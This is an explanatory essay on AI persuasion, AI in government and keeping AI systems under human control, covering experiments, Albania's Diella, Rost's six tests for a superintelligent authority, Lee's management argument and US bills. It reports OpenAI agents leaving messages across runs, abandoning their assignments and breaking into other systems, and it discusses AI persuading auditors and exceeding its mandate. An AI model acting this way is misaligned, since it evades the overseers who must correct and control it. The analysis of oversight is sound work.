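The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a system to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. People could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

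In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fading is less reassuring for elections than for public opinion in general, because a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before the vote.

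Getting voters into such a conversation is much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed it to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks later, some of those who had used the unmodified chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their minds.

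The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by an estimated 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. More exposure didn't seem to help, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their views no more than others. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

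One percentage point could still decide a close election. A candidate who would otherwise lose by 49.6% to 50.4% would win if 1% of voters switched to him. But if only a fifth of voters used the chatbot, the shift would be 0.2 points and he would still lose. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects in a prominent election or on an issue that divides the parties.

Party loyalty gives voters some protection against persuasive AI systems. A voter who would never abandon her party may elect a weak candidate, but an AI system will have trouble talking her out of her loyalty. Critics of voters tend to complain about party loyalty and rhetoric together, but voters who go by rhetoric are easy targets for such a system.

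Ministers could be easier to influence than voters. The covert chatbot had few chances to influence people because most seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but a minister who asks an AI system for policy advice every day gives it a chance nearly every time. Officials already change politicians' preferences by how they present information. Hackenburg and colleagues point to a related danger, that a system with aims of its own could persuade its auditors. Neither experiment tested ministers or auditors, who may be more sceptical than paid study participants.

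An AI system can persuade people without being in control. If a campaign uses one like a speechwriter, the candidate still chooses the aims. If every campaign depends on the same few systems, the companies that build them gain leverage, as Hackenburg and colleagues observe, because they can decide which positions the systems will argue for. The system itself would gain control only if it chose whom to help and nobody could stop it.

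### Whether people would hand decisions over

Some people say they would welcome AI in government. In 2021 Spain's IE University asked people, for its report *European Tech Insights*, whether their country should replace some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, and in Spain 66% were, although 69% of British respondents were against. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, found in its international surveys that people trusted their chatbots more than their elected representatives. Such answers may mostly reflect a low opinion of politicians, and they had no effect on who governs.

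Wuttke and colleagues studied how people respond when they learn more about the risks of using AI in government. They analysed the answers of 1,198 people in Britain who each read about tax administration, welfare claims and decisions on bail. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others an AI system did the routine parts and brought clear benefits. The rest mentioned the same benefits but added a risk that the government would become dependent on the system, that nobody could see how it reached its decisions, or that citizens couldn't effectively challenge them.

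On a seven-point scale, reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also increased people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points. When people read about a risk as well, that sense rose much more, from 4.14 under human administration to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level under human administration. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

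Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which good early results lead a government to extend its use of AI until people notice what they have lost and turn against it. Their experiment measured how people felt just after reading a paragraph about a risk, so it doesn't show whether those people would vote against a government whose AI system paid their benefits on time.

Few people seem to be letting AI decide how they vote so far. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that about one in 10,000 American conversations with its Claude models in the last week of September 2026 included a request for a voting recommendation.

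Albania has gone further than most countries in giving AI a role in government, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement (the state's purchases of goods and services). Until then Diella had helped citizens obtain documents through a government website. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that this would free them of corruption.

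Diella's appeal was loyalty more than competence. It had no relatives in the construction business, and it didn't need to know more about building roads than the officials did. In terms of the hospital example, Rama was promising a delegate without bias, but the people who build and configure such a system can bias it. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors were pursuing a case against the heads of the state agency that had developed Diella, whom they suspected of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That is a journalist's allegation, and the suspicions about the agency's heads don't show that anyone tampered with Diella's decisions.

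Rama later described the project more modestly. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it.

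Formally, Albania has delegated a task to an AI system, Diella, without giving it control. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. Diella's actual authority depends on how often officials examine its recommendations and reject them. If they sign every recommendation unread, Diella decides the tenders in practice.

### Six tests for an AI authority

Rost considers what would happen if governments openly gave a superintelligence authority over one limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Humans could override or dissolve it, and they would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost even assumes that the system tries to do its job. The table shows how it fares on six tests that Rost takes from political theory and AI safety.

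| Test | What it asks | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people check its power to interfere in their lives? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
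| Subsidiarity | Does it deal only with problems that lower levels of government can't solve? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Subsidiarity fails because an AI system that succeeded would be hard to keep within its limits. If it handled treaties well, legislatures would have good reason to let it handle trade disputes too. In a pandemic, it might act beyond its mandate and get permission afterwards. Each extension could be sensible and democratic, and the lower levels of government would still end up with little to do.

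People have sometimes handed back great power on time. The Roman republic appointed dictators for up to six months in an emergency. One of them, Cincinnatus, is said to have dealt with a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned after about sixteen days. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans and lived among people who expected him to give up power and could make him suffer if he didn't. A superintelligence might have no such reasons to resign.

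Rost also argues that some of the checks on a superintelligence would weaken together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, other checks still work, because legislators can see that inflation is 9% when the target is 2%, question the governor and appoint a new one. For a superintelligence, legitimacy requires citizens to understand its reasons, accountability requires overseers to judge its performance, and non-domination requires anyone who wants to challenge it to recognise when it has gone wrong. All three would fail if nobody could evaluate the system for themselves.

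The other three tests have separate weaknesses, so a country that could no longer judge an AI system's decisions might still be able to turn it off, although it would have trouble knowing when to do so.

One could object that tests designed for democracies are bound to reject a superintelligence. Rost replies that the tests aren't simply rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results on them. This reply works well for most of the tests, but less well for non-domination. A system fails that test if it has power that people can't check, however well it behaves, and Rost is describing a superintelligence that people can't check.

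Legitimacy fails only if people can't follow the system's reasoning even when they can see all of it. In some fields they don't have to follow it. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a Google DeepMind paper, recounts how some 10,000 OpenAI agents proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians didn't have to repeat the agents' search to know that the result was correct. A paper building on the proof appeared the next day.

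No program can check in this way whether a region should close its small hospital, because the answer depends partly on what the people there care about. Rost suggests restricting any such authority to fields where people can judge the results. That would rule out many of the decisions for which people most want a capable leader.

### Whether ordinary management is enough

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks much of the worry about control is unnecessary. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that the methods people use to supervise one another should also work on AI agents, sometimes better than on people.

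A new employee usually gets a key to her own office but not to everyone else's. Security specialists call this the *principle of least privilege*. Companies can apply it more strictly to AI agents than to people, because they can make a fresh copy of an agent for each job. They can put the copy in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, with only the files it needs. If they don't like the result, they can delete the copy and start again. For important decisions, Lee recommends that someone write a proposal and others criticise it before anyone carries it out, as careful organisations already do.

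Lee doesn't believe that competition will force companies to give up human review. Suppose an AI system designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year. Two weeks of review would add about 4% to the total time, and the chief executive might notice something she forgot to ask for. Banks and hospitals could already work faster with fewer checks, but they keep the checks because mistakes are expensive. This argument is convincing for factories but weaker for decisions that software can carry out at once, such as changing prices or moving money, because two weeks of review would take far longer than carrying them out.

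Lee's experience shows how review can lapse. While he was testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept asking him to approve commands whose purpose he often didn't understand. He got tired of this and gave it blanket permission for many of them. Like the minister who signs proposals she hasn't studied, he could still refuse but mostly didn't. He concludes that limiting what an agent can access works better than approving its every step.

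Events in 2026 exposed a difficulty with that too. Sunehag describes how, before the break-in at Hugging Face that July, OpenAI's agents used shared files as message boards across hundreds of separate runs, leaving findings and tasks for later runs. Agents that read the notes abandoned their own assignments and joined the collective projects. Deleting a copy achieves little if it has already left instructions for the next one. Lee could fairly answer that a sandbox containing a shared file is not sealed, so OpenAI had not followed his advice.

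One of Lee's readers made the more basic objection that sandboxes and human approval don't protect us from a system that can hack its way out or talk us into approving. Lee had written that people would insist on proposals they could understand. But a clear proposal can still leave out the one fact that would have led people to reject it, as the Air Force's advice to Kennedy did.

Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so he and Rost disagree less than it seems. Lee is describing agents whose work a competent reviewer can judge, while Rost has in mind an agent that nobody can review in that way. Ordinary management might work for years and then fail in one field after another as reviewers become unable to tell good proposals from bad ones.

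### Who could overrule the system

One way to keep that ability is to stop the systems from getting too far ahead of people. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards to pass one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

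Their plan needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A company could then stay within the limit while its model got much better at planning or persuasion.

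Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous AI models. None had become law by early December. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

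Sunehag argues that companies should train AI agents to leave agreements, commitments and priorities to their users. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website with an investment of $100,000. Under Sunehag's rule, the agent could research products and direct other AI workers without asking. If a supplier's agent offered a two-year contract that went beyond the user's instructions, the user would have to decide whether to accept it.

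| Proposal | Who could overrule the system | On what information | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The companies in the agreement | A measure of ability, and evidence about safeguards | Holding back more capable systems |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator | Evaluations | Blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Evaluations before release | Refusing approval, or blocking the model |
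| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator | Evaluations, including by staff inside the companies | Blocking the model, or slowing the growth of capabilities |
| Leaving commitments to users | The user | Mostly what the agent reports | Rejecting the commitment |

OpenAI's agents began coordinating during training and broke into other systems during tests, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late. Evaluators inside the company might have found the message boards if they had looked at the right files. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three on the timing of information, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

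A veto over a model is also imprecise, because it blocks the whole system. A regulator could block the system that chooses tax audits, but somebody in the tax office would first have to notice that it was picking the wrong firms. Sunehag's rule applies to individual decisions, which the user can refuse. But the user learns about a commitment from the agent proposing it, much as Weber's monarchs learned about their countries from their officials. The rule also depends on training the agent successfully and on the agent recognising which commitments go beyond its instructions, and even then it protects only the user's control.

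All the proposals need people who can evaluate AI systems without relying on what those systems tell them. Of these measures, only a limit on capability would directly help people keep up with the systems they evaluate, which is a good reason to take Altman and Brockman's plan seriously. But an agreement among rivals lasts only while each prefers to stay in it, and a company that left could gain a lead. The government could enforce a limit more reliably if it had the power the SAFE AI Act would give it. Either way, someone would still have to find a better measure than perplexity.
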